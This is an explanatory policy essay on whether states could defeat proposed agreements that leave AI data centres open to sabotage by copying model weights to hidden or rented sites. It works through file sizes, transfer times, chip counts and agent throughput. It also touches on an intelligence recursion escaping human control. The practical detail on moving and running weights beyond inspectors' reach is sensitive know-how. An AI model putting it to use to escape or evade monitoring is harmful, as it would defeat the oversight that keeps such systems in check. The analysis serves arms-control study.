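# Copying model weights as a way out of agreements that keep AI sites exposed

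## What would an agreement to keep AI sites exposed do, and what is breakout from it?

An exposure agreement is a form of arms control for artificial intelligence (AI) that has been proposed but not adopted. States that joined would promise not to harden, bury or hide the data centers behind their most capable AI systems, so that each could watch the others' projects and disable one that became threatening. The idea grew out of a 2025 proposal for keeping any single country from gaining dominance through AI. It is modeled on a Cold War treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay largely undefended against each other's nuclear missiles.

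One objection to such an agreement is that a finished AI model is a file, unlike a missile defense, whose radars and launchers mostly stay where they were built. The model's owner can copy the file to computers abroad or underground and keep using it after an attacker has wrecked the site that produced it. An agreement that keeps sites exposed might therefore hold back the development of new models while doing little about the use of existing ones.

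### What a model consists of

A current AI model is a long calculation. The computer turns a question into numbers, uses repeated multiplication and addition to combine them with a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and turns the result back into words, images or instructions to other software. The weights hold what the model has learned. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, a guide for policymakers, lists them separately from the code for training a model and the code for running it.

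Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, which start as arbitrary values. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the right one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of data. For the most capable models, this takes a great many specialized chips weeks or months. Developers then usually train the model further, generally on a smaller scale, to make it better at particular work such as programming. This stage is called post-training, and developers increasingly seek improvements from it, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international scientific assessment.

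Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. It doesn't change the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable software and enough chips can do it, and none of these has to be at the site where the model was trained. The number of chips needed depends on the model's size and how much work it has to do. Analysts often measure capacity in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Hidden compute is chips that a state runs, at home or abroad, without the other parties' knowledge. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so copies of these open-weight models can no longer be kept in one place.

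### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Its central concept is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds. Because every state expects this, none has much reason to make such a bid.

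The argument rests on what a state might do with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the case that such a state could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, perhaps including weapons that cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent. No promise of peaceful use would reassure other states. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation builds the next. That could turn a small lead into one that no other state could overcome. It could also end with nobody in control of the result, which would alarm even the leading state's allies.

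The threatened sabotage varies in severity. Near the bottom is covert tampering that degrades a training run, followed by open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centers. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a longer escalation ladder. After cyberattacks come deniable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut a site's fiber-optic cables, then the assassination of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and finally nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would ruin electronics across much of the United States. A state would presumably begin low. A small attack shows the target the attacker's limits and leaves time to negotiate, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to clarify the ladder in advance for that reason. They also point out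 that the attacker can stay anonymous, since a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it, even if it could never prove who was responsible.

All this assumes that AI projects are easy to damage, and Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons why they are at present. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers that are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Security at most laboratories is lax. The best chips come through supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. A developer could fix some of this, but only with time and effort that would otherwise go into staying competitive. Nearly all of these reasons concern building a frontier model, and may not apply to running one.

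*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for formal understandings between states not to fortify their AI data centers, because fortification would undo any deterrence that comes from leaving them vulnerable. Rivals could also see it as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that well-funded projects might use so many AI systems to fix their own software flaws that even a determined state could not hack them. If the projects also resisted other kinds of sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and that standoff would be dangerously unstable. Delaney concludes that anyone who favors MAIM should support putting data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest grade of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor the sites and sabotage them through software.

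Critics have questioned whether states would carry out such threats and whether the threats would deter anyone, and Hendrycks and Khoja have replied to several of them. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then attack American projects, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then back down. Each later estimate assumes the earlier claims hold, so together they give roughly a one-in-four chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more.

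### The treaty behind the idea

The precedent for agreeing to stay vulnerable is the 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty). The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to deploy a defense of their whole territory against long-range missiles, or lay the groundwork for one. Each could defend two small areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each area. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area per country.

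The reasoning behind the bargain, which can seem odd because a missile defense kills nobody, goes back to the 1960s. Late in 1966, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended against using a proposed US system called Nike-X to shield cities from a heavy Soviet attack. McNamara reasoned that Soviet planners, like American ones, wanted to be certain that they could absorb a first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return. If an American defense took away that certainty, they would build more missiles until they had it back, and the United States would be no better off. He called this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" in a September 1967 speech, recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). The 1966 memorandum did allow that a limited system, at about $4 billion, might be worth having against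 a small Chinese force or an accidental launch.

Another worry was that defenses could make a crisis more dangerous. If one side has accurate missiles and a partial defense, the defense could not stop a full attack, but it might stop the few missiles that survived a surprise attack. Striking first then looks like a way to avoid the worst outcome, and because the other side can see this, both have a reason to shoot early. Matthew Bunn makes both arguments in *The ABM Treaty*, a book from about 1990, and stresses how heavily the contest favors the attacker. In the Battle of Britain, a defense that shot down eight percent of the attacking bombers on its best days protected London well because the same bombers had to keep coming back, whereas a nuclear warhead has to get through only once. Under the treaty, in the words of FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, each country left "unchallenged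 the penetration capability" of the other's retaliatory missiles.

According to Bunn, the drafters designed the terms so that building a nationwide defense would take several years of observable activity, which gave the other side time to respond. The treaty therefore banned mobile and space-based systems, which need little preparation on the ground, and allowed new early-warning radars only at the edges of each country, facing outward. It also forbade the parties to station the limited systems abroad. Each side checked on the other with satellites and similar means, and promised not to obstruct the other's monitoring through deliberate concealment. In 1983 the United States announced that it had detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one, and Moscow eventually agreed to dismantle it.

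It is harder to establish whether the treaty steadied deterrence. Bunn, an advocate, calls it the most successful arms control agreement up to that time because neither superpower built a nationwide defense, but he concedes that both might have held back anyway. Offensive arsenals kept growing after 1972, and Bunn claims only that they would have grown faster without the treaty. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left six months later. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, President George W. Bush argued that the treaty hindered defenses against terrorists and "rogue states".

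The analogy applies to AI only in part. The ABM Treaty left cities open to attack while each side kept the means to retaliate. An exposure agreement would leave the AI projects themselves open to attack, and the threat is to disable a project in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and treat the nuclear parallel as a teaching aid, resting the case for MAIM on features of AI. The radars and launchers that the treaty limited were bulky, slow to build and visible to satellites. Frontier data centers share these traits, but the weights they produce do not, and this feature of AI weakens the case for MAIM.

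### Two forms an agreement could take

Agreements to limit frontier AI remain hypothetical, so Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, draws on existing agreements to ask when limits on AI development should relax. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds a significant gap in US strategy even on the simpler problem of deterring theft and sabotage of American AI. It proposes committing to specific responses, such as sanctions, against anyone who attacks that infrastructure, which works against keeping AI sites exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja think a minimal form of MAIM needs no treaty, because states can already spy on and damage each other's projects. They reserve verification and enforcement for more stable versions.

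The terms of an exposure agreement are therefore open, and much depends on which sites it covers. A narrow agreement would expose only training sites. The parties would report the data centers where they train large models, making them declared sites, and leave them unfortified. Owners could put data centers that only run models anywhere and protect them as well as they liked. A broad agreement would expose every large AI site, whatever work it does.

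A state that copies its best model into a bunker and runs it there violates the broad form of the agreement if the bunker holds enough chips to count as a large site, but it does not violate the narrow form. Even under the broad form, the other parties would still have to find the bunker. Running the model across scattered small sites might not violate either form.

Hendrycks and Khoja write of not hardening AI *development*, which suggests the narrow form, an agreement that covers only training sites. But the recursion they most want to deter is a huge fleet of AI systems doing research, and much of that work is inference. If existing models were good enough to do it, such an agreement would not cover much of the activity they fear.

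Restricting only training can still be a sensible aim. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities but deliberately preserve access to current AI. This approach works if the danger lies in models that nobody has built yet, but much less well if an existing model would give its owner the dominance MAIM is meant to prevent.

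### Breakout and its clock

Breakout means abandoning an agreed limit, openly or secretly, to gain the capability the limit was meant to prevent. Breakout time is the time from a state's decision to do this until it has that capability. In nuclear diplomacy, the term refers more narrowly to the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet by a former senior official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, puts that amount at about 27 kilograms of uranium enriched to more than 90 percent U-235.

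Breakout time is best known from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Before the talks, Iran's breakout time was two or three months. American negotiators wanted at least a year, which the Washington Institute says would leave time to detect a dash for a weapon and respond by diplomacy or force. The deal does not state this figure. Iran International's *US Officials* explains that it followed from the limits on how much enriched uranium Iran could hold and on the number and type of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it.

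The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) shows how Iran's breakout time was estimated. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the effort of enriching it to 90 percent, so the roughly 200 kilograms of 20-percent gas that Iran held before a 2013 interim accord gave it a long head start. The accord eliminated that stock. The 2015 deal then capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stockpile at 300 kilograms for 15 years, and limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years. Together these limits lengthened the breakout time to about 12 months. The United States withdrew in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by December 2020 the breakout time had fallen to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021).

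The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* cautions that Iran's breakout time covered only producing enough uranium gas for one bomb, not building the bomb. Former US officials thought that building it might take about another year. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 estimated six months for the material and about two years for a weapon. Breakout time also didn't measure intent. It shrank in 2019 and 2020 while the State Department judged that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. The limits could lengthen Iran's path to a bomb, but they didn't remove what its engineers already knew.

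Breakout time under an exposure agreement depends on which capability the parties want to forbid. If it is a new and more powerful model, a state breaking out would have to assemble chips and power at a hidden or fortified site and train the model there, which takes time and leaves traces, much as uranium enrichment does. If it is the use of an existing model beyond the reach of sabotage, the state needs only to copy a file and have chips ready to run it, and it could do both before signing the agreement.

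The second case has no close parallel in uranium enrichment. A country that has enriched enough uranium for one bomb must enrich more for the next, but a model can be copied without being trained again. The starting point matters for breakout in AI, as it did in Iran, so *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay that proposes basing an AI pause on its breakout time, includes existing models in the calculation.

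### The objection in steps

No single text seems to argue the whole case that copying defeats exposure. Different writers supply different parts of it. Assembled, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Weights are small and easy to copy. Next to the data center that produced them they take up almost no room, and making a copy leaves the original intact. How much this helps a state depends on how quickly it can copy and move the weights of a full-size model.

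2. A copy works without the site that made it. With chips and software in place elsewhere, the loss of the training site does not stop the model from running. The value of such a copy depends on what a state can do with it on the hidden compute it has.

3. Copies are hard to find. A stored file gives off no heat and shows up in no satellite picture, though the chips that run it may do both. The test here is whether inspectors can find or count copies, or can at least find the chips.

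4. Exposure therefore restrains training but not use. Even if the premises hold, this could overstate the case, because a model that its owner can no longer retrain at scale may lose its value as others advance. It has to be set against what an exposed training site still restrains.

Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage works by denying a rival the results of its project, and surviving copies of the weights may weaken that threat. If they do, negotiators would have to decide whether an agreement should cover weights. Today's laws on moving weights across borders give some evidence of how such a rule works in practice.

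## How quickly can trained weights be copied and moved?

The largest AI models of 2026 probably take up between one and ten terabytes, and a fast line between data centers can carry a file of that size in minutes. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, and a few ordinary hard drives can hold ten of them. The size of a particular model depends on how many weights it has, which developers call its parameter count, and on how much storage each one takes:

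file size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers can choose how many bytes to use for each weight. They commonly train with 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, and often round the weights to 8 or 4 bits so that the finished model needs less chip memory to run. A model with a trillion parameters takes 2 terabytes at 16 bits, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4 bits.

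Open-weight models give the firmest figures, since anyone can see how large the download is. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* puts the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes. That is about 0.56 bytes per parameter, so Moonshot must store most of the weights at around four bits. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model when it came out. The largest Chinese models before it, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, had 1.6 trillion parameters each, according to AAP's *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*.

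DeepSeek published V4-Pro as a base version, which has not had post-training, and a finished version with the same number of parameters. Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which reproduces the developer's specifications, lists eight-bit storage for most of the base version and four-bit storage for most of the finished one. By the formula, the base version should take about 1.6 terabytes and the finished one somewhat more than 0.8.

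Models of this kind use only a small share of their weights for each word fragment they process. NVIDIA (2026) lists an updated V4-Pro with 1.65 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, uses eight of its 384 groups of weights, known as experts, at a time, according to AI Beat (2026). Using fewer weights reduces the computation needed to run the model, but the whole file still has to be moved because the next fragment may need different experts.

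An owner could speed up the transfer by rounding the weights further. AMD's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-NVFP4* reports that a four-bit version of V4-Pro scored 94.77 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, down from 95.38 percent. This was an easy test, since the problems are easy for current models and DeepSeek already stored most of the weights at four bits. Rounding a model from 16 bits might reduce performance more on harder tasks. Ordinary file compression would shrink the weights less, because weights compress poorly compared with text, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*.

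The leading closed developers don't publish the sizes of their best models, so any figure is an estimate. Rinberg and colleagues assume about 1 terabyte for a frontier model. A commenter on their post suggested 1 to 10 terabytes. The comment relied partly on Elon Musk's statements that xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 have 3 trillion parameters and that Grok-5 would have 6 trillion. It also cited a February 2026 Anthropic report that mentions "multi-terabyte model weights". At four to eight bits per weight, 6 trillion parameters would take 3 to 6 terabytes.

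### Sending the file over a line

Network speeds are in bits per second and a byte is eight bits, so the time to send a file is:

transfer time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ line speed in bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so moving it over a line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table applies the same calculation to other sizes and speeds. Many homes have a connection of 100 megabits per second, while links between data centers can run at 100 gigabits per second.

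| File size | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second | 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1.56 terabytes (Kimi K3) | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 5 terabytes | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 6.7 minutes |

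Even a model ten times the size of Kimi K3 would take only about three and a half hours to transfer at 10 gigabits per second.

The times in the table assume that the line runs at full speed and carries nothing else. At half that speed, the transfers take twice as long. The owner will also want to encrypt the file before sending it. The recipient then has to decrypt it and check that it arrived undamaged, usually by computing a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. Finally, the recipient has to load the weights from storage into the memory of the chips that will run them.

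Each of these steps requires another pass through the whole file. If the storage at the receiving end handles 2 gigabytes per second, one pass takes about 8 minutes for a 1-terabyte file and about 42 minutes for a 5-terabyte file. Three passes, for decrypting, checking and loading, would add roughly 25 minutes for the smaller file and two hours for the larger one. This extra time would hardly matter on a home connection. On the fastest line in the table, it would far exceed the transfer time, and the storage could not write the data as fast as it arrived. Engineers can shorten the delay by spreading the file over many drives and doing several steps at once. Even without these measures, an owner with a 10-gigabit line could have a 5-terabyte model loaded elsewhere in three or four hours if suitable machines were waiting.

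### Carrying the weights by hand

Model weights can be moved without a network. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, carried the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, in locked metal briefcases. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet. This account comes from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 report based on a visit to the laboratory.

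Neither organization described the delivery when it announced the project, so the claim about the briefcases relies on Vox's reporting. The installation itself is well documented. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, which by then was on a classified network. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirms that the company put reasoning models on the machine for researchers at all three US nuclear weapons laboratories to share. The other two laboratories are in Albuquerque and near San Francisco, so a single copy in a guarded building can serve people far away.

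The time it takes to carry weights by hand hardly depends on the size of the file. Carrying 5 terabytes in a case for 12 hours is equivalent to sending them over a line at about 930 megabits per second, and carrying 50 terabytes in the same case is equivalent to ten times that speed. Copying 5 terabytes to and from the drives adds about 40 minutes at each end, at the storage speed assumed above. Vox does not give the size of the o3 file, and the number of briefcases is not a reliable way to estimate it, since OpenAI may have packed spare copies or split the file for security.

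This method would suit a state that wants a copy in a bunker, because the bunker doesn't need an outside connection fast enough to receive the file, and the transfer doesn't cause an unusual burst of traffic from the data center that holds the original.

### Copying by the owner

OpenAI gave Los Alamos the weights willingly. A state that breaks an exposure agreement by copying a model developed in its own country is in much the same position, and its task is far easier than a thief's. A thief has to break into the developer's systems, reach the weights and get them out before anyone intervenes. Limits on outgoing data can slow a thief down, but an owner can lift them, use the fastest line available and start again if a transfer fails.

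A government may not own the weights it wants to copy. Private companies developed the leading American models, so the US government would need a developer's consent or some legal means of compelling it. This could easily take longer than the copying. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced its agreement with OpenAI at the end of January 2025, more than three months before the briefcases arrived. That gap is weak evidence of how fast a government could act in an emergency, because nobody has explained what happened during it and the project was not urgent. A government that foresaw a need for a protected copy could settle the legal and contractual questions well in advance.

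### Copies that predate an agreement

The owner of a widely used model may not need to make a new copy. A large AI service runs the same model on many groups of chips at once, and each group needs the weights. Companies commonly spread these groups over data centers in several regions to shorten delays for users and keep the service running if one site fails. They also keep backups. Developers don't usually publish the locations of all these copies, so outsiders can't say how many copies of a given closed model exist. But when the briefcases reached Los Alamos, OpenAI was already offering o3 to the public from its usual data centers, so the copy on Venado was an additional one.

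Copies of open-weight models spread even further. Willison found seven companies offering access to Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day its weights came out. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, open release effectively makes outside companies' computers part of a model's distribution system, which helps Chinese developers who are short of chips. Because the weights are public, any state that wants a copy of Kimi K3 in a bunker can already download one.

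Copying and moving weights quickly can shorten breakout time. If the forbidden capability is running an existing model out of reach of sabotage, and a copy is already at the protected site, copying adds nothing to the breakout time. If the chips and staff are there too, the breakout time may be zero. The state could have reached this position without cheating, by placing the copy there before any agreement existed. Moving weights would also give the other parties far less warning than the years that the ABM Treaty's drafters counted on.

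An early copy goes out of date because it contains the model as it stood on the day of copying. A better model trained later at a declared site has to be moved separately, which takes the hours or minutes given in the table. A rule against moving new models would therefore still serve a purpose, even if older ones were already out of reach.

Some updates to an existing copy are very small. Developers can leave a model's original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), to use with them. Rinberg and colleagues put the typical size of a LoRA at 10 to 200 megabytes. At 100 megabits per second, a 200-megabyte LoRA would take 16 seconds to send. More extensive post-training can change weights throughout the model, and the owner would then have to send most or all of the file again.

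### What must travel with the weights

Serving software runs a model by loading the weights, dividing them among the chips and handling incoming requests. For open-weight models, good serving software is free to download. For example, AMD provides a single command that starts its version of V4-Pro on eight chips using a public program called vLLM. Closed developers may use their own serving software, written for their chips. They would have to send that too, though it is much smaller than the weights. If the protected site had a different kind of chip, engineers might need to rewrite parts of the software, which could take much longer than the transfer.

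A copied model may also start up but run incorrectly. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with a set of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, for checking whether outside companies had set the model up correctly. AI Beat argues that having the weights is different from deploying them correctly, and that the gap widens as models get larger. A badly configured model may still produce fluent but worse answers, so the fault is easy to miss. An owner can find such faults more easily because its engineers can give the original and the copy the same questions and compare the answers.

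A model meant to do more than answer questions also needs tools. To write software, it needs somewhere to run and test the code. To do research, it needs documents and data, which somebody has to bring to an isolated site beforehand. Much of the valuable material was already at Los Alamos. According to Vox, moving Venado to a classified network gave the model access to some of the most sensitive US data on nuclear weapons.

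The site also needs people who know how to keep the system working. Written instructions can cover some of this, but experienced engineers may have to travel with the weights or train a local team. They would have to find out, for example, why the model runs slowly on a particular machine or fails on long requests.

There is little evidence on how long all this takes. Seven companies offered Kimi K3 on its release day, so experienced hosts can have a very large model in service almost as soon as its weights are public, although some may have received the files early. The installation at Los Alamos, the first of its kind, provides a looser upper limit. By Vox's account, scientists there were using the system for general research before Venado moved to the secure network in August, so the installation took less than about three months from the delivery in May, and possibly much less. Neither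 case involved a closed model going to a secret site, where fewer engineers could help and the machines might be less familiar.

A state could do most of the setup work ahead of time. It could install an older model at the protected site, train the staff on it and fix any faults before the site was needed. To switch to a newer model of similar design, the state would then have to do little more than copy over the new weights and repeat the checks. The site's chips would determine how much work the new model could do.

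## What can a state do with a hidden copy?

A state with a hidden copy can cross three thresholds. Possession means having the file somewhere rivals can't reach. Limited use means running a few instances, each of which is one copy of the weights loaded into chips and ready for work. Mass use means running enough instances to serve an army or stand in for a large research staff. A state can reach possession within hours by copying the file, but limited use and mass use take chips, which somebody has to make, ship, power and cool.

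A hidden copy has some value even if the state cannot run it immediately. A state that lost its declared sites to sabotage would not have to train the model again, though it could not use the copy until it found chips.

### Fitting the model into memory

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit into the fast memory attached to the chips. The smallest number of chips that can hold it is:

number of chips = file size ÷ memory per chip, rounded up

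An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 chips. A model with two trillion needs at least 25. Nvidia's later chips have more memory, so a model needs fewer of them.

| File size | H100 (80 gigabytes) | H200 (141 gigabytes) | B300 (288 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 13 | 8 | 4 |
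| 1.56 terabytes (Kimi K3) | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 terabytes | 25 | 15 | 7 |
| 5 terabytes | 63 | 36 | 18 |

Servers usually hold eight chips, so an owner would use 16 H100s for the trillion-parameter model, which is the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. A single server with eight B300s could hold Kimi K3. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million by November 2026. That would not be expensive for any government that can develop a frontier model.

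These chip counts are minimums, because a running model also needs working memory. It stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the current task to avoid computing them again. In a 2025 paper, DeepSeek's engineers put this at about 70 kilobytes per token for their V3 model and 516 kilobytes for Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta. A task with 100,000 tokens of instructions, code and notes would therefore need about 7 gigabytes with DeepSeek's design and 52 with Meta's. Sixteen H100s that hold a 1-terabyte model have 280 gigabytes to spare, enough for 40 such tasks at once with DeepSeek's design or five with Meta's.

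A state without AI chips could still run the model on ordinary servers, but very slowly. To write one token with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a server has to read the model's 49 billion active weights from memory. At one byte each, that is 49 gigabytes, so a server that reads 500 gigabytes per second could write at most about ten tokens per second.

### How many agents the chips could run

AI chips work much more efficiently when they handle many tasks together, because they can read a set of weights once and apply it to all of them. The useful measure of this efficiency is throughput, the number of tokens each chip generates per second across all its tasks.

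DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for its chatbot and developer service over 24 hours in late February 2025. The service used an average of about 1,814 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. It processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, or about 1,070 output tokens per second per chip. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second.

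An agent is a model that works through a long task in steps, using software tools as it goes. Agents are more demanding than chatbots, and the best closed models may be larger than the one DeepSeek was serving, which had 671 billion parameters. The middle estimate in the table below assumes that:

- every chip is an H100 and works around the clock;
- the larger model and longer tasks cut throughput to about a tenth of DeepSeek's figure, or 100 tokens per second per chip;
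- each agent writes 50 tokens per second without a break.

This gives two agents per chip. The low estimate cuts throughput to 25 tokens per second, which gives one agent for every two chips. The high estimate keeps DeepSeek's throughput, rounded to 1,000 tokens per second, and slows each agent to 20, which gives 50 agents per chip. That figure really applies to chatbots, whose tasks averaged about 5,000 tokens in DeepSeek's data.

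| Chips | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 agents | 200 agents | 5,000 agents |
| 1,000 | 500 agents | 2,000 agents | 50,000 agents |
| 10,000 | 5,000 agents | 20,000 agents | 500,000 agents |

The tenfold cut is a guess, and the true figure for a particular closed model could be much higher or lower. Improvements in serving software since early 2025 would raise the numbers, as would the time agents spend writing nothing while they wait for a program to finish. A model with many more active weights than DeepSeek's would have lower numbers.

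The table also doesn't show how much useful work the agents would do. At 50 tokens per second, one agent writes 4.3 million tokens a day, far more than any person could, but much of that is intermediate reasoning and failed attempts.

The sites would be very different building projects. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 100 of them draw 140 kilowatts and 10,000 draw 14 megawatts.

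### Small jobs and large ones

When a job can wait, a state can make up for a shortage of chips by running them longer. A hundred chips do as much computing in a year as 10,000 do in about four days. A small hidden site is therefore best suited to work that has no deadline and whose results stay useful after the computing is done.

Searching for software flaws fits this description. A program of ten million lines has perhaps 100 million tokens. DeepSeek's chips each read about 3,900 tokens per second, in addition to the tokens they wrote. At a tenth of that speed, 100 chips could read the whole program in about 43 minutes, or roughly a thousand times in a month. The agents also have to run the program and test for the flaws they suspect. But the attacker needs only a few serious flaws, and can keep them until it wants to use them.

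A single scientific or mathematical result can be just as valuable, and once it is written down, people can use it without the model. The amount of computing needed to find one is much harder to predict, because the model might succeed on its first long attempt or fail a million times.

Replacing a research workforce takes far more chips. If one agent did the work of one researcher, matching a staff of 100,000 would take 50,000 chips under the middle estimate. The real number could be much higher or lower, because one agent might do the work of several people or might need several others to check its work. Research on AI itself also needs chips for experiments, because testing an idea for a better model usually means training one. An intelligence recursion would involve this kind of research, so a few racks in a bunker would not be enough for it.

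A wartime service is harder to run because its users can't wait. Suppose a million soldiers and officials have access to the model, and five percent of them are using it at any moment. If those 50,000 people only ask questions, the high estimate applies and 1,000 chips are enough. If each has an agent planning supply routes or sorting through intercepted messages, the middle estimate applies and the service needs 25,000 chips. It also needs spare capacity and working connections to all its users, which a hidden site may not have.

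A small site that produces a few lasting results would be the hardest case for an exposure agreement. How serious this is depends on whether current models can produce results that matter to a state, and in 2026 there was good evidence that they can.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have been there all along. They do not affect the newer US standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously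 planned.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not name an algorithm affected by the encryption flaws their models found, and they described the findings as no immediate threat to the public. The US government's assessments are hard to reconcile. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), on December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, it joined two other federal bodies in a statement that found no immediate and widespread threat.

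Even on the milder reading, a state would want to be the only one with this sort of result. A government that could read some of its rivals' encrypted traffic would gain a great deal by keeping quiet about it. It would keep the advantage even if it lost the model the next day, because the method would fit in a document.

The case is weaker evidence about how much a small hidden site could do. Neither company disclosed how much computing the work took, and both are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. The models might have needed a few dozen chips or many thousands. Both companies also have very large data centers and expert staff, which a hidden site might lack.

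In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's researchers had used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to greatly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to survive quantum computers. They had also used it to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, so the work became considerably more important strategically in under five months.

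Two laboratories found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a state could not count on keeping such a discovery to itself for long. The companies similarly note that American laboratories are not the only ones. The advantage also shrinks as other countries change their encryption, though messages recorded earlier would stay vulnerable.

The models had not been released, so other states could not test them. States judge a rival's AI mostly by what they can test, so a hidden copy of an unreleased model might be able to do things they have not prepared for.

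### Renting chips abroad

A state can run its copy on rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025, and that about 9 million of them are available to rent. Renting 10,000 would take up about 0.1% of that rentable supply. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 1,000 chips would cost $72,000 a day.

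A data center's operator can see who pays, which chips they use and how much data goes in and out. The operator may not know which model is running, and a front company can conceal the real customer. Governments usually know less than the operator does. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't tell how China uses American computing power unless it requires providers to identify their customers.

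A state that rents machines depends on an operator who can cut it off at any time, and whose government can order the cutoff. The state also has to load its best weights onto those machines, where the operator might copy them. Some chips can encrypt data while they work on it, which makes copying harder, but the operator can still shut them off. Renting would therefore suit a short job better than a reserve copy that has to survive a crisis.

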